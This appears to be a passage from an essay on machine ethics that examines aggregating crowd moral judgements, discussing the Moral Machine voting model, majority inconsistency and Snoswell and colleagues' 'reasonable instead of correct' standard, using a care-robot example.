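They started with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters and fitted a separate model to each voter. The model describes an outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and the voter's weights β show how much each feature counts. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

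P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β · (x − z) is the weighted sum of the differences between the outcomes, and Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The team then averaged all the voters' weights, because a car with failed brakes has no time to consult over a million models. Finally, the car applies a voting rule to the preferences that the averaged weights imply. The team reserves this last step for emergencies that neither engineering nor the law can resolve.

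They proved that, with a model of this form, the choice between common voting rules hardly matters. Plurality, Borda and several others all pick the option that scores highest under the averaged weights, though it may tie with another. This doesn't contradict the example with three winners, because the theorem covers a single model in which preferences vary randomly around one average, and no such model could produce the votes in that table. The 40 people who would accept the refusal and the 35 who would keep persuading are opposing camps, but averaging treats them as random variation around one typical voter.

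The decision to average is therefore the important one. Suppose three voters compare two outcomes, and the weighted sums are 1, 1 and −4. The first two voters each prefer the first outcome with a probability of 0.84, while the third almost always prefers the second. If each voter's model counts as one vote, the first outcome wins with about 56% of the vote. If the system averages the sums, it gets −0.67 and chooses the second outcome. The model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so it can't distinguish a voter who cares a lot from one who just follows a simple rule. This weakens the possible defense that averaging rightly gives strong preferences more weight.

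Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Noothigattu and colleagues call this agreement "accuracy", but it measures only how well the averaged model reproduces the vote, not whether the vote was right.

They also couldn't check whether the individual models would vote as the real people would, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together in a new case. The individual models were probably rough, since they were based on only about 14 answers per voter. In a simulation with 10 features and five options, models fitted to 30 answers per voter produced the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time.

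The team expects much of the noise to cancel out across voters, and accepts that using features such as gender and profession to decide who lives may be contentious. They also describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. Polling these voters is much easier to defend than polling anyone who visits a website, because they know the work and have to live with the results.

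*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to a version in which one option is better than another if a majority prefers it. Many well-known voting rules again select the best option in this sense, and the paper treats the agreement between the two versions as a justification for choosing that option. This agreement makes the choice less arbitrary, but if the voters share a prejudice, all of these rules can pass it on to the machine. The paper also says that people shouldn't be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

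### Reasonable instead of correct

Outside extreme cases, Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral questions have a single correct answer, and they warn that combining people's answers may produce inconsistent results. Suppose three nurses all believe that a robot should accept a refusal only if the patient understands it and the dose can safely wait, and that it should always accept one if both are true. They judge the same patient like this:

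| | Does she understand? | Can the dose wait? | Accept the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers break the rule all three accept. A robot that matched the majority on every question would therefore score 100% for agreement even though its answers were inconsistent.

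Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask machines to be reasonable, which is what people with different moral outlooks ask of each other. They take this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who applied a narrower version to politics. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. People who disagree with such an agent can still predict what it will do and cooperate with it. Its justifications must also be the real grounds for its verdicts, but none of the 69 papers they reviewed had investigated whether this was the case.

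Suppose a patient refuses a tablet, and 55% of people would accept the refusal, 45% would call a nurse, and nobody would force the patient to take it. Scoring an agent against the majority would mark calling a nurse as wrong, just like using force, whereas scoring it by reasonableness would mark only the use of force as wrong.

The proposal lowers the standard that an agent has to meet, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, which reasons are adequate and which cases are morally similar. If the acceptable range includes whatever a large share of people would tolerate, it would once have included slavery. Letting philosophers set the limits reopens the dispute about their expertise.

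That may still be progress, because people who disagree about the best action can often agree about the worst. Researchers could test this by asking people on both sides of a dispute to mark the answers that no decent person would give. If both sides mark the same answers, the limits rest on much wider agreement than a 55% majority. It is unclear how much of this anyone has tried, because Snoswell and colleagues found a few papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable but later describe this part of their proposal as "still untouched".

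A looser standard also makes it harder to tell agents apart. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between accepting the refusal and calling a nurse would pass whichever it chose, so researchers would need the consistency test to detect it.

### Models of people and agents that act

These problems don't arise for a model that is only meant to describe people, because it has to reproduce their answers, including their mistakes. If nurses pay less attention to quiet patients, a model of nurses should reproduce that pattern, but an agent meant to act well shouldn't.

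Making a model of people more accurate therefore isn't enough to make it a good agent. A researcher has to remove people's errors, and the data don't show which answers are errors. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine were less willing to save criminals than to save other people. Some would call that a prejudice and others might defend it as a considered moral view, and the answers fit both descriptions.

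One robot may need both a model that predicts people's decisions and a model that makes its own. Before it calls the night nurse, the care robot might have to predict whether she will take a quiet patient seriously. The prediction should reflect any bias she has, so that the robot can make sure the patient gets help. The developers would have to test the two models separately, because copying the nurse's bias makes the prediction more accurate but would make the robot's own decisions worse.

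### What the data can still contribute

Most arguments about what an agent should do contain factual premises. Someone might argue that robots should respect refusals because patients whose refusals are overridden start hiding their pills, which harms them more than a missed dose would. Only a study can show whether patients do this and how the harms compare. If patients don't hide their pills, this argument fails, although one could still defend the same policy by appealing to the patient's right to decide.

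Users' acceptance also matters morally. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that an ethical machine is useless if its users don't accept it. For example, a robot that decides well can't help patients who switch it off. But patients might also accept a robot that flatters them, so acceptance is one benefit to weigh against others and doesn't make the robot's decisions right.

People's considered judgements can also count as evidence for or against a moral principle. Suppose a principle implies that a robot should deceive patients whenever this saves time, and almost everyone who has thought about it disagrees. The principle could still be true, but its defenders would have to explain why so many people are wrong. Researchers can find out how many people share a judgement and whether they keep it when they get new information or the question is worded differently. A judgement that reverses when the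 options appear in a different order is weak evidence.

If informed people remain divided after hearing each other's reasons, the robot has a good reason to call a nurse instead of deciding alone. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act is also a moral decision. A patient may need the dose before the nurse arrives.
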